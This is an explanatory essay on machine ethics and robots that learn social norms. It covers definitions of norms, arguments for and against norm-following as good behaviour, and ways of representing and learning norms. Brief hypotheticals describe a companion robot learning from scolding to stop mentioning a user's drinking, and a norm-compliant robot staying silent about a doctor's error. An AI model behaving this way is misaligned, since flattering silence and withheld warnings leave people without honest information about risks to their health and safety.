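# Robots That Learn Social Norms: Why Norm-Following Is Taken for Good Behaviour, and the Objections

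## What social norms are and how they entered machine ethics

A social robot is a robot built to interact with people in ways that resemble human social behaviour. Suppose a hospital gives one to a patient as a companion. The patient tells it that her doctors have found a life-changing illness, and the robot cheerfully replies that this is great to hear. It has broken no law, and it may have recognised every word she spoke. People on the ward would still call the reply wrong, because they expect a serious response to grave news. They are relying on a social norm, which is a rule for acting in a given context that enough members of a group follow and demand of one another.

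Machine ethics is research on building machines that behave in ethically acceptable ways. Many machine ethicists and roboticists want robots to learn social norms because they think a robot that follows the norms of the people around it will benefit them. Critics reply that a norm is only what a group expects, and that the expectation may be biased, unwanted, outdated or wrong. The dispute depends largely on what a norm is, which philosophers have not settled.

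### What makes queuing a norm

Eriksson (2015), in *Social Norms Theory and Development Economics*, used the bus queue to show that a norm is more than a common pattern of behaviour. Most people at a bus stop line up, and most also believe that they ought to. Their wish to line up is conditional, so a passenger may gladly wait her turn while most others do the same, but no longer want to once they start to push.

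The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri built one of the most influential definitions out of these materials. Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, takes a behavioural rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P meets two conditions:

- **Contingency.** Each of these people knows that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
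- **Conditional preference.** Each prefers to conform to R in such situations, provided that she holds two beliefs. One is an empirical expectation: enough of P conforms to R. The other is a normative expectation: enough of P expects her to conform. Some people also need to believe that others want them to conform and may punish or reward them.

A passenger at a bus stop knows the rule about queuing, believes that the others will queue and that they think she should, and for those reasons prefers to queue.

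Bicchieri adds that S must be a situation of mixed motives, in which people's interests conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. A selfish passenger does best by pushing while everyone else waits, but if all push, all do worse than if all had waited. Writing her own action first and the others' second, she ranks the outcomes like this:

(push, wait) > (wait, wait) > (push, push) > (wait, push)

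Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Pushing pays her whatever the others do. A passenger who follows the norm, and whose two expectations hold, has a different ranking:

(wait, wait) > (push, push) > (push, wait) > (wait, push)

She now does best to wait when the others wait and to push when they push. The crowd has two stable states, an orderly queue and a scrum, and which one it settles into depends on what its members expect of one another. This is why Bicchieri describes norms as bundles of self-fulfilling expectations. A norm can therefore exist while nobody follows it. If a rumour spreads that no one in town queues any longer, people who are willing to wait begin to push, but queuing remains a norm among them as long as enough of them would wait again once they expected it of each other.

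Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood dropped the preference from the definition. In their book *Explaining Norms* (2013), as Dietrich and Spiekermann quote it in *What are social norms?* (2026), a principle is a norm within a group if and only if a significant proportion of the members hold normative attitudes that correspond to it, and a significant proportion know that a significant proportion do. Normative attitudes include beliefs about what people ought to do and dispositions to resent or disapprove of those who do otherwise. So queuing is a norm if most passengers think people ought to queue and know that most others think so too, even if nobody queues or wants to.

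The four philosophers defended this with invented cases, and Gaus (2014) recounts two of them in his review of *Explaining Norms*. In one, everyone in a group judges that nobody should urinate in a public pool, disapproves of it and feels guilty about it, but does it anyway, wrongly assuming that the others don't. The four say that this group has a norm against urinating in pools, and conclude that the definition of a norm cannot require actual compliance. The other case is an objection to Bicchieri's model. In it, everyone follows a rule but secretly has no desire to. Gaus was unpersuaded. He doubted that a theory of norms should have to match every intuition English speakers have about the word, and he credited Bicchieri's model with surprising hypotheses that experiments later supported.

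Both definitions place the norm largely in people's minds, which is a problem for a machine that has only cameras and microphones. A recording of a bus stop shows people standing in line but not what they expect of one another. Some norms also produce no visible compliance. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in debt. A norm of repaying favours governed their conduct, but an observer would have seen only people avoiding favours.

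Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a norm arises when enough members of a group publicly express support for a requirement, often without words. Londoners, for example, maintain the rule of standing on the right of an escalator by tutting at people who stand on the left. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the view that norms are based on attitudes or practices. Against definitions based on attitudes, they imagine a group whose members each dream, independently, that the others expect some action of them, and who wake up believing it and acting on it. The members then have all the attitudes such definitions require, although nothing social has happened. If Dietrich and Spiekermann are right, an observer could in principle witness a norm being made, but it would have to understand wordless signals such as tutting.

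### Preferences, habits, values, laws and moral rules

Most robotics work on norms needs a definition that is simpler to apply. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, treat a norm as an instruction that enough people in a given context follow and demand that others follow. Unlike Brennan and his co-authors, they require that people actually follow the instruction, so the rule about the swimming pool would not count as a norm.

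Norms differ from preferences in that people demand that others follow them. Many people put milk in their coffee, as Malle and colleagues observe, but they do not require others to do so, whereas they do require customers to line up for the coffee. Collective habits also lack this demand, which Bicchieri explains by people's reasons for acting. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect others to. But a person who was cold would keep her coat on even if the rest of the city stopped wearing them, because her reason for wearing it does not depend on what others do.

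Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity cover a much wider range of actions and settings than norms do. "Respect the patient's dignity" is a value, while "Lower your voice when she tells you bad news" is closer to a norm because it specifies an action and an occasion. Institutions write laws down and back them with formal penalties. The penalties for breaking a social norm are informal, ranging from a disapproving look or gossip to ostracism, and sometimes there are none.

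Moral rules are harder to distinguish from social norms. Bicchieri distinguishes them by whether people's compliance depends on what others do and expect. Someone who refuses to kill would normally refuse even if others killed, and her reason is not that others expect it of her. Brennan and his co-authors look instead at how people justify the rule. Oxford dons pass the port to the left at least partly because that is the done thing at Oxford, so this is a social norm. People who hold a moral norm think its justification cannot rest even partly on what people do. Gaus objected that this distinction leaves no room for rules of justice that people hold conditionally, such as respecting property so long as others generally respect it too.

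Researchers who build robots mostly treat social and moral norms together, and the hospital case partly justifies this. One visitor might call the cheerful robot tactless and another might call it cruel because of the same sentence.

### What people do and what they demand

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which concern what people in a group do, from injunctive norms, which concern what they approve of or demand. Malle and colleagues include both in their definition. They call the first prevalence, which is the share of a community that follows the norm. They call the second normative demand, which is how strongly the community requires or forbids the action. Others call this deontic force.

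What people do and what they demand of each other usually change together, but they can differ. Bicchieri describes a culture in which many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribery, yet bribing officials is widespread and tolerated. A machine that learned only from conduct there would learn to bribe. If it learned only from what people condemn, it would predict their behaviour badly. A difference can also develop over time, because a community may still strongly demand something after many of its members have stopped doing it.

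Descriptive and injunctive norms influence people differently. McDonald and Crandall (2015), reviewing psychological research, report a finding that descriptive norms had more influence on people focused on achieving gains than on people focused on avoiding losses, while the influence of injunctive norms did not vary in this way. Whether people follow a norm also depends partly on who is there to see them. Eriksson describes an experiment in New York's public toilets in which people were much more likely to wash their hands when somebody else was in the room, although they were unlikely ever to meet that person again. A count of how often people follow a rule therefore does not, by itself, show how much of their behaviour is due to being watched.

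### From ethical principles to local norms

Machine ethics began with questions about harm and moral agency rather than social norms such as queueing or bedside manner. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opened with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one. A year earlier, *Artificial morality* (2005), by the same three authors, had set the field the aim of designing artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. This was a much less demanding standard than being a moral agent, since a machine would not need to be conscious or feel guilt. It would need what Wallach and Allen later called functional morality, which a review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents as the capacity to regulate one's behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect.

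The iron that switches itself off is an old, crude version of this. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, gave that example in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). He also counted the academic works connecting robots with ethics: 41 before 2004, 88 from 2005 to 2009, and 170 from 2010 to 2014.

An iron needs no ethics because its makers can foresee what might go wrong. A Yale Scientific article on Wallach's views applies the same point to a robot that cares for the elderly. If the robot can do very little, its designers can list the awkward situations in advance, such as a patient refusing her medication, and program a response to each. Once it acts more independently, they can no longer predict every situation, and the robot has to judge for itself. Wallach distinguished two basic ways to equip a robot to do this, and a combination of the two.

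In a top-down approach, designers give the machine a limited set of principles, perhaps a whole ethical theory, and the machine works out what they imply for each case. This is attractive because an ethical theory is meant to answer every question, provided someone can state its principles explicitly. But a principle such as "cause no needless distress" doesn't mention tone of voice, so a robot at a patient's bedside would have to work out for itself that cheerfulness can hurt one patient and help another who is going home.

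A bottom-up approach starts without an explicit theory. The machine acquires its standards through learning or artificial evolution, or engineers adjust it until it behaves as they want. Wallach (2007) traced the idea to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning. A hospital robot built this way might learn from thousands of bedside conversations which replies comforted people and which upset them. It could pick up details that no designer would think to write down, but it would also pick up any bad habits in the conversations.

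Hybrid approaches combine the two. Designers might, for instance, fix a rule that the robot never conceals an emergency from the nurses, but let it learn manners from people on the ward. In 2010 Colin Allen admitted that researchers were a long way from hybrid machines with anything like human moral sophistication. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, Allen (2010) asked, more modestly, whether a machine with only part of these capacities would be better than one with no sensitivity to moral considerations at all.

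Norms entered this debate as something for machines to learn. Wallach and Allen (2009) argued in *Moral machines* that robots with social tasks need some capacity to learn local norms, and expected such robots to recognise what they should and should not do in a given social situation. On Bicchieri's account, a rule can be a norm in one population but not in another, which helps explain why robots would need to learn norms locally. Many prohibitions, such as the one against staring at a passer-by, appear in no legal code, so newcomers to a country learn them by trial and error, and a designer in another city cannot simply look them up. In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz later drew the stronger conclusion that nobody could program the vast network of human norms in advance and that robots would need algorithms to acquire and update them.

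This argument is about how a robot can find out what people expect. Whether it should do what they expect, and whether doing so makes its behaviour good, are further questions that the definitions of a norm leave open. Bicchieri's conditions concern knowledge, preferences and expectations, those of Brennan and his co-authors concern attitudes and knowledge of attitudes, and none of them requires the rule to be a good one. Bicchieri warns that many norms bring no social benefit and are hard to remove once established, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry notes that many are inefficient and even widely unpopular. The robot that learns to answer grave news gravely has learned a considerate norm, but it would learn an inconsiderate one in the same way.

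## Why norm-following is taken as a mark of good behaviour

Suppose the hospital robot now answers its patient's grave news in a low voice, as people on the ward would want. Researchers who favour norm learning would call this an improvement, by which they could mean any of three claims. The necessity claim is that the robot could not have treated her well without following the ward's norm. The evidence claim is that its compliance is a sign that it treated her well. The identity claim is that treating her well consists in following the norm, so a robot that has complied has thereby treated her well.

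The identity claim is the strongest, since anyone who accepts it must accept the other two as well. The necessity claim lends the evidence claim some support, but perhaps very little. Suppose the robot has a hundred possible replies to the patient. Fifty comply with the ward's norms and ten are good, and all ten good replies are among the fifty. Then

P(good | compliant) = P(good) / P(compliant) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

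A compliant reply is twice as likely to be good as one picked at random from the hundred, but four out of five compliant replies fail the patient. So a designer who knows only that good replies must comply has no reason to stop improving the robot once it complies.

Following norms also differs from norm competence, which is the capacity to represent, learn, activate and apply them. A competent robot could recognise a norm and deliberately break it, and a silent toy complies with a library's rules without any competence. Some arguments for norm learning show only that robots need norm competence.

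### What communities need

Malle and colleagues gave the broadest argument in 2019. They wrote that no human community can exist without norms, and that many past communities with poor systems of norms died out. They thought it reasonable to infer that communities of people and machines will not succeed without norms either. Robots that enter human societies must therefore conform to norms, and their engineers need to know how people represent, learn and update norms.

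The premise that human communities need norms is hard to dispute, since people who shared no expectations could barely get past each other in a corridor. But a community can need a system of norms without needing every norm in it. A hospital ward needs a settled way of deciding who tells a family that a patient has died, but it may not need a rule that junior nurses never correct a doctor. The argument supports the necessity claim in general, because a robot on the ward will have to respect many of its norms, but it doesn't help a designer tell which ones.

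The step from people to machines also needs support, because communities get by with some members who follow few norms. The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, give the example of a therapy dog in a care home. People train the dog to be safe and reliable around the residents, but nobody demands that it reason ethically. A community might manage its robots in the same way and direct most of its norms at the people who own and operate them. The comparison is weaker for robots that talk. A robot that answers patients' questions can do harm through what it tells them, so training it to be safe would soon involve the norms of conversation.

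The premise about extinct communities counts against the identity claim. If a community can fail because its norms are poor, its members may contribute to the failure by following them faithfully. So Malle and colleagues accept that some systems of norms are better than others, and their argument supports giving robots good norms at least as much as it supports giving them the existing ones.

### Benefit, trust and prediction

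Robots are entering health care, education and security, where people will expect them to follow the relevant social and moral norms. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) argue that a robot that does not follow these norms is unlikely to benefit the community and may cause damage, and that people will not trust it.

This argument also supports the claim that norm-following is necessary for good behaviour. It concerns robots that ignore norms and leaves open how much good a robot would do by following them. A surgeon with dirty hands is unlikely to help her patients, but she needs more than clean hands to be a good surgeon.

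The paper's opening sentence might take the argument further, because it describes norms as rules that people expect community members to follow "for the benefit of the community as a whole". If norms do benefit the community, a robot's compliance is evidence that it is behaving well. But Malle and colleagues leave benefit out of their working definition, which, like the one from 2019, refers only to what people do and demand. A researcher who applied it on a ward would not distinguish a rule that protects patients from one that protects lazy consultants, provided the staff demanded and followed both. Treating compliance as evidence of good behaviour therefore requires a separate finding that most of the ward's norms are good for the people they affect.

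Care staff knock before entering a room and ask before touching a patient because they have learned from long experience what upsets people. A robot that knew nothing else about a patient would do better to follow these norms than to improvise. By default, a designer can reasonably treat norms like these as evidence of good behaviour, and can check their purpose by asking the patients.

The argument from trust faces a different difficulty. It shows at most that a robot must follow norms if people are to trust it, and not that it deserves their trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins draw on philosophers who distinguish trust from reliance on the grounds that a person feels betrayed when someone she trusted lets her down, but only disappointed when a thing does. They also ask what the public would be trusting in a robot with moral competence. If it is the algorithm, people need to know how it works.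 If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, they need standards and certification. A robot's good manners provide none of these. A companion robot with a good bedside manner could win a patient's confidence and then tell her the wrong dose of a drug.

Malle also argued, in his Robohub article, that a robot that could infer people's mental states and appreciated their norms would be far better at predicting their behaviour. He treated prediction as a means to interactions that are safe, effective and satisfying for people, and suggested that people might trust robots to babysit toddlers only if the robots could understand human behaviour and respond appropriately to it. But a robot can use norms to predict behaviour without following them, and bad norms are as useful for this as good ones. In the culture Bicchieri describes, where bribery is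 widespread and tolerated, a robot that knew this could foresee that an official would want a bribe and still refuse to pay.

People can in turn predict what a robot will do if it follows their norms. Even critics of norm-compliant robots accept that norms help people to coordinate in this way. Suppose that everyone in a hospital corridor keeps to the left. The left was no better than the right until most people walked there, but now a delivery robot on the right is a nuisance. The identity claim is nearly true here, since passing people well in a corridor consists of little more than keeping to the side they expect. It does not extend to most of the ward's other norms, which affect people's health, privacy or standing, because what those norms require matters as well as whether people share them.

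### Norms as the base of moral competence

Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz make the most developed case for norms in their work on moral competence. In *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), they proposed that any robot that collaborates with people, looks after them or helps them must have moral competence. They divided human moral competence into four components: a system of norms with the language needed to communicate about it, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (2015), they made moral vocabulary a separate component, for a total of five.

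One of their examples shows what moral cognition involves. Sharon took a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. A robot needs a norm against stealing to recognise that she may have done something wrong, but to judge how much blame she deserves, it must also consider whether she acted intentionally and could have done otherwise. They report that about 75 per cent of people judge from that description alone that Sharon acted intentionally. People become more certain if the story adds that she was homeless and needed a shirt, and less certain if it adds that she forgot to take the shirt off before leaving the fitting room. A robot with moral cognition would have to revise its judgement in the same way.

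An agent needs more than the ability to detect violations to act well. Young children notice many violations but often have difficulty fitting norms into their own plans, so Malle and Scheutz treat decision-making as a further element. Norms also apply to the tone in which a robot communicates. A robot that coldly remarked that a man deserved significant blame for hitting a child in the face could upset its listener, even if its judgement was correct, because people expect such criticism to come with concern or outrage.

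Malle and Scheutz conclude that moral competence requires having and mastering a system of norms, because people use moral norms as the standard when they evaluate decisions and conduct. The other elements of moral competence depend on this system, since without norms a robot would have no violations to detect and nothing to justify or apologise for. Malle and Scheutz also predict that people who perceive a norm system and at least one of the other elements in a robot will treat it as a moral agent that has some rights and obligations and can be blamed.

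This supports the necessity claim, but only for competence with norms, not obedience to them. Malle and Scheutz come closer to the identity claim when they remark that one might argue that judgements, decisions and communication become moral by relying on moral norms. That argument depends on what "moral norm" means. If it means a correct moral standard, acting well does mean meeting it, but a robot cannot discover such a standard just by observing a ward. If it means a rule that the ward's members demand and follow, a robot can learn it, but the rule may be wrong. Anyone who confuses the two meanings will treat a local rule as if it were correct.

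The two authors guard against some of this by not claiming to determine what "true" moral competence is. They set out to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another. They also hold that competent moral action takes more than imitating people who conform to norms. A robot would have to work out its options, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and settle on a course of action that it could still revise. The framework is best read as a theory of what would lead people to regard a robot as morally competent, and people can be wrong about a robot's competence, as they sometimes are about each other's.

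At one point Malle and Scheutz judge a robot's conduct by how much pain its decisions cause, rather than by whether it follows norms. LaChat had argued earlier that a moral robot must be able to feel the pain of others. They reply that a person can feel others' pain and still act immorally, so the feeling cannot be what matters. If a robot made decisions that minimised others' pain by some other means, such as careful attention to people's emotional states, few people would insist that it was not acting morally. A robot might sometimes meet this standard by breaking a norm.

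### Acceptability, close relationships and norm alignment

Engineers have no settled moral theory to build on, because philosophers disagree about which one is right. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recall the philosopher Ryan Tonkens's argument that trying to build moral machines is moot, because universal agreement on a theory to program is impossible. Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018), in *From social interaction to ethical AI*, avoid the problem by aiming for machines whose behaviour people find socially acceptable. They want the machines to learn from social rewards, but they think plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can, is too limited. They suggest that engineers think of the machine as having "needs", which would connect the rewards it receives to more abstract goals.

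An engineer could treat acceptability as a practical substitute for goodness, a version of the evidence claim, or could decide that a robot's goodness is nothing more than its acceptability, a version of the identity claim. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish acceptance from acceptability, which raises a problem for both claims. They observe that people accept smartphone software that tracks their location, but that this does not make the tracking acceptable. Acceptance shows what people put up with, sometimes without knowing much about it. It will work best as a substitute for goodness where people understand what the robot is doing and are free to object, and a patient who depends on the robot may not be free to do so.

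Setman (2021) argues in *A willingness to be vulnerable* that people should welcome social robots into interpersonal relationships only if the robots have a capacity that works like the human capacity for social norms. One reason is that people in such relationships are psychologically vulnerable and attach great significance to each other's attitudes. Another is that people tend to attribute minds to machines, often more than the machines' abilities justify. Programming a robot in advance to obey rules would not be enough, because the human capacity involves an open-ended responsiveness to correction, for example through praise and blame.

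This argument supports the necessity claim for one kind of relationship, and the requirement is again a capacity. It does not show that a robot with the capacity will be a good companion, because a robot that responds to correction will also learn from bad correction. Suppose a lonely man scolds his robot every time it mentions his drinking and praises it when it changes the subject. A responsive robot will learn to say nothing, whereas a good friend might accept the scolding and bring the matter up again.

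People may also want different things from robots than from each other. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 432 adults in the United States about norms of care, hierarchy, transaction and mating in seven kinds of relationship, including those between co-workers and between close friends. Depending on the condition, they described the parties as two humans or as a human and a superintelligent AI. They concluded that the norms of human relationships may not extend seamlessly to AI. If so, a robot could treat its user exactly as a human friend would and still behave in a way the user thinks is wrong for a robot. Arguments based on what people expect of one another would then need evidence about what people expect of machines.

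Scheutz has since proposed norms as a better aim for the whole field. Engineers commonly call making a machine's behaviour consistent with human values the "value alignment problem". In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), he argued that they should call it "norm alignment", because machines have no values, and norms depend less on individual assessment and do more to regulate social behaviour. He explained that holding an open umbrella over his head during a meeting would violate nobody's values but would clearly be outside social norms.

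The umbrella example supports the necessity claim by showing that a robot could respect everyone's values and still behave very strangely. The remark that machines have no values is weaker support than it seems, because value alignment concerns the values of the people a machine affects, and they have those values whether or not the machine has any. The umbrella is also an easy case, because the norm doesn't conflict with people's values. The two may well conflict in a meeting where custom allows the most senior person to interrupt everyone else, and a robot would then have to choose between them.

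Scheutz would start robots with the law and larger principles, such as not killing, not stealing and being polite, then adapt these to the culture and circumstances and add local norms. Starting with law and principles gives some protection against bad customs. How much depends on whether adapting a principle to a culture may include weakening it, which he leaves open.

A system he recently patented also shows how the claims differ in practice. It clones the robot's operating system and tests the robot's behaviour in simulation. If the robot meets the standards for norms, it continues to operate in the real world; if it fails, the system can override its intended actions or shut it down. The necessity claim is enough to justify stopping a robot that fails, but letting a robot continue because it has passed requires the evidence claim, and therefore some reason to think that the norms in the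 test are good.

### The charge that researchers assume norms are good

Critics of norm-compliant robots contend that much of the research on them implies, or states outright, that people and therefore robots should respect norms because norms represent ethically sound behaviour. In the critics' view, people follow norms mainly because others expect them to. People often follow norms that conflict with their own ethical or political views, and they adopt and abandon norms for unpredictable and sometimes arbitrary reasons. So following a norm does not show that someone has acted well. The critics support this with seven more specific problems, including biased norms, norms that people privately dislike and outdated norms.

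The charge fits the opening of the 2020 paper, where Malle and his co-authors describe norms as rules for the benefit of the community. It fits Wallach and Allen less well, although the critics cite *Moral Machines* as an example, because they claim only that robots need to be able to learn local norms. Malle and Scheutz disclaimed any account of true moral competence, and Scheutz now puts law and general principles ahead of local custom. None of them asserts the identity claim outright.

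The critics have a stronger case about what the research leaves out. In 2019 Malle and colleagues set out requirements for an artificial agent with norm competence. It must handle prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, recognise its context, estimate how many people follow a norm and how strongly they demand it, resolve conflicts between norms, and organise norms in a structure. Neither the agent nor its designer is required to judge whether a norm is good. Where norms conflict, the agent is to keep violations as minor as possible, and a violation counts as more serious the more strongly the community demands the norm. On a ward where staff insisted on deference to doctors and only mildly encouraged one another to report mistakes, a robot that met these requirements would keep quiet if it saw a doctor make an error.

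An engineer could answer that this describes how human norms work and that judging them is someone else's job. That is a fair division of labour as long as someone judges the norms before the robot reaches the ward, which is roughly what the critics ask for. They call the work on norm-compliant robots worthwhile and think the robots may well benefit their users and society. They recommend that roboticists draw on sociology and political theory, and that they involve users and marginalised groups in deciding which norms a robot should learn. The two sides differ mainly over how much scrutiny a norm should get before a robot learns it.

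### Whether robots need moral reasoning at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are more sceptical. They examine machine ethicists' reasons for building artificial moral agents, by which they mean robots that reason about the moral side of a situation without real-time human input and in a way that goes beyond safety and security. A robot that lowers its voice whenever its software labels a sentence as bad news does not qualify, because it follows a norm without reasoning about anything. A robot with the competence that Malle and Scheutz describe would qualify, so their challenge applies to the more ambitious forms of norm learning.

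Some machine ethicists hold that machines capable of moral reasoning are inevitable because robots are already entering hospitals and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, and that a machine without such a role does not need moral reasoning. For example, an AI system called Corti listens to emergency calls, estimates the risk of a heart attack from the caller's breathing and speech, and reports it to the operator. Lives depend on the call, but the operator makes the decision, and nothing forces anyone to hand that decision to the machine.

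Scheutz argued that the only way to minimise harm to people is to build morally competent robots that detect and resolve morally charged situations as humans would. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people have always made dangerous technology safe by other means. Lawnmowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws around small children. They add that Scheutz's reasoning would extend to any device that might cause harm, even a kettle that leaked personal data over the internet. This point is weak, because Scheutz was writing about agents that choose between actions, which a kettle does not do. The comparison with guards is better, but designers can fit guards only against hazards they have foreseen. The cheerful reply hurt the patient because of what she had just said, which a door sensor could not detect.

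Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose restricting where a machine operates as another remedy for hazards that nobody can foresee. AlphaGo's designers might not know its next move, but this did no harm because the program only played Go. A hospital could likewise limit its robot to reading out the dinner menu. They also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need moral competence because robots are unpredictable, and then to promise that the public will trust them.

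Two instructive cases concern machines that refuse immoral requests. In the first, an elderly man at home asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Learning norms would not settle whether a good robot would bring it, because people expect a helper both to respect an adult's choices and to look after his health. In the second, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner by car, but a breathalyser detects the alcohol and the engine will not start. The norm against drink-driving is a good one, but enforcing it here might get her killed. If the best course is to let her drive, the necessity claim is false in its strict form, since good behaviour sometimes means breaking a good norm.

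Other machine ethicists hope for robots that reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that nobody could recognise such a robot without a standard of moral truth to judge it by, and that people who left moral reasoning to machines might lose their own skill at it. Norm learning largely avoids the first objection, because its defenders want robots to meet ordinary human expectations. But there is no reason to expect a robot that learns only to match the people around it to behave better than they do.

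Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that the burden of proof lies with machine ethicists. They call for a moratorium on commercialising robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues. They also want developers to call their products "safe robots", because calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it may care for them.

Machine ethicists who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the term "artificial moral agent" more broadly. They include both explicitly ethical machines, which designers intend to behave ethically, and implicitly ethical ones, which designers build to avoid unethical consequences. Many of the safe robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend would then count as artificial moral agents, so the dispute is partly about terminology. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would probably reply that this broader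 usage reduces ethics to safety, which is one of their complaints.

In *Making Moral Machines*, the philosopher Paul Formosa and his colleague Malcolm Ryan reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. They weigh the arguments on both sides and conclude that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly. As robots become more involved in rich social contexts, they argue, it seems inevitable that people will have to equip them with moral skills. Neo-Aristotelian philosophers have since objected that machines carry out operations whereas people act voluntarily, and that the two call for different kinds of evaluation. Formosa and Ryan's disagreement with van Wynsberghe and Robbins is largely about whether people can keep robots out of rich social contexts or restrict what they do there. Restrictions would do little to limit a program that plays Go, but they would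 remove most of the conversation that a hospital buys a companion robot for, though the hospital could also decide not to buy one.

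## How a robot represents, learns and acts on norms

A robot with norm competence needs some record of what people expect, where they expect it and how strongly. Without one it could not explain a norm to a nurse or weigh it against another. In 2020 Malle and colleagues wrote this record as a tuple, a list of five entries in a fixed order:

N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

S is the community in which the norm holds, C is the context and A is the action. D_f is the deontic force, which runs from -1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permitted action, to +1 for the strongest prescription. P is the prevalence. Suppose people at one hospital want anyone who brings medicine to a patient's room to announce themselves. Then S is the hospital's staff and patients, C is delivering medicine to a patient's room, and A is announcing oneself. If people demand this moderately and four in five of them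 do it, an engineer might set D_f at 0.5 and P at 0.8.

English words already form a rough scale of deontic force. People largely agree that "forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" and that "required" is stronger than "suggested", so an engineer can turn ordinary words into approximate numbers. Prevalence needs a separate entry in the tuple. Malle and colleagues described an earlier proposal in 2019 that treated prevalence as the uncertainty around the estimated force, but this would misrepresent Bicchieri's example of bribery, where people may be certain that bribery is wrong and still pay bribes. Neither the tuple nor the working definition behind it includes a norm's purpose or whether people privately endorse the norm.

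Malle and his co-authors picture the robot's norms as a cube, with contexts along one edge, actions along another and deontic force along the third. Each slice holds the norms for one context. Most of the robot's possible actions have no value in a given slice, so the robot treats them as irrelevant there. This saves a lot of computing, because a robot that checked every step of every plan against every prohibition would never finish planning. Prescriptions are more manageable because they give the robot goals, while prohibitions only stop it from pursuing some of the goals it has.

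The robot must also know which of its norms apply in a given context. "Be quiet in a patient's room" seems to contradict "answer the patient's question" unless the robot treats a room where the patient has just asked something as a separate context. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, explored two models of how a context activates norms. In one, the robot first decides what kind of situation it is in and then retrieves the norms for it. In the other, single features activate single norms, so that a sleeping patient activates "be quiet" and someone else's phone activates "do not touch". The robot then relies on the right features occurring together in the world.

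### What a robot can observe

People learn norms from four kinds of evidence, according to the 2019 paper by Malle and colleagues, and each is incomplete. Explicit instruction is the most direct. A sign or sentence can name the action, and its wording can indicate the norm's force ("you must") or prevalence ("everybody here does"). But people seldom state their norms, and when they do, they leave out most of the conditions. For example, a robot that hears "keep your voice down" does not learn whether the rule still applies when a patient has stopped breathing.

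Behaviour is much more plentiful. A newcomer to a cafeteria looks around to see whether customers clear their own tables, and children infer norms in this way from the age of two or three. Prohibitions are harder to learn by watching, because people who obey them usually leave nothing to observe. A robot that watched a hospital ward for a month would probably never see a nurse read a patient's letters or juggle, but a norm explains only the first absence. Behaviour also doesn't distinguish norms from desires. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. Malle and his co-authors suggest that uniformity is a clue, since people queue in much the same way but eat ice cream in many different ways.

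The consequences of behaviour are better clues. Everyone at the stand would prefer to be served immediately, so those who wait are giving up something they want, and people who do that are probably following a norm. Behaviour that benefits others, such as holding a door open, also suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a robot would have to work out what a person wanted and what she gave up, which no algorithm could do in 2019. The two clues also don't always appear together. A junior nurse who keeps quiet about a doctor's mistake makes a sacrifice that benefits nobody, except perhaps the doctor. A robot might detect that norm by looking for sacrifices but miss it by looking for benefits, though missing it would not make the robot any worse.

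Approval and disapproval are the fourth kind. When people scold someone for jumping a queue, they reveal a prohibition, and the intensity of the scolding suggests how strong it is. People less often praise others for following a norm, such as waiting in line. Disapproval usually requires a violation, so it is scarcest in communities that follow their norms well, which is where one would most like to train a robot. Malle and colleagues concluded that observation alone would not produce a norm-competent robot. They recommended giving it some norms in advance and letting it learn the rest.

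### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent is given rewards and searches for the behaviour that earns the most. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with observations of what people do and searches for a reward function (an assignment of values to outcomes) that would make their behaviour a sensible way to collect reward. A robot can then use that function to plan its own actions.

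At the beach, such an algorithm would assign value both to eating ice cream and to standing in line. It could not record that people object when someone cuts in line but don't care if someone goes without ice cream. Ignoring people's roles causes a similar error. In a classroom where thirty pupils sit quietly and one adult walks about talking, the algorithm might classify the teacher as breaking the norms. An engineer could correct this by including each person's role in the context, but would have to know beforehand that roles matter.

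People can also respond to a robot's actions directly, with approval or disapproval. If those people are trustworthy, the robot could learn which actions are appropriate in particular contexts. But it would learn by trial and error, and few hospitals would let it distress dying patients while it learned what not to say. It could practise in a simulated hospital first, although Malle and colleagues suspect that building one may be as hard as giving the robot the norms directly.

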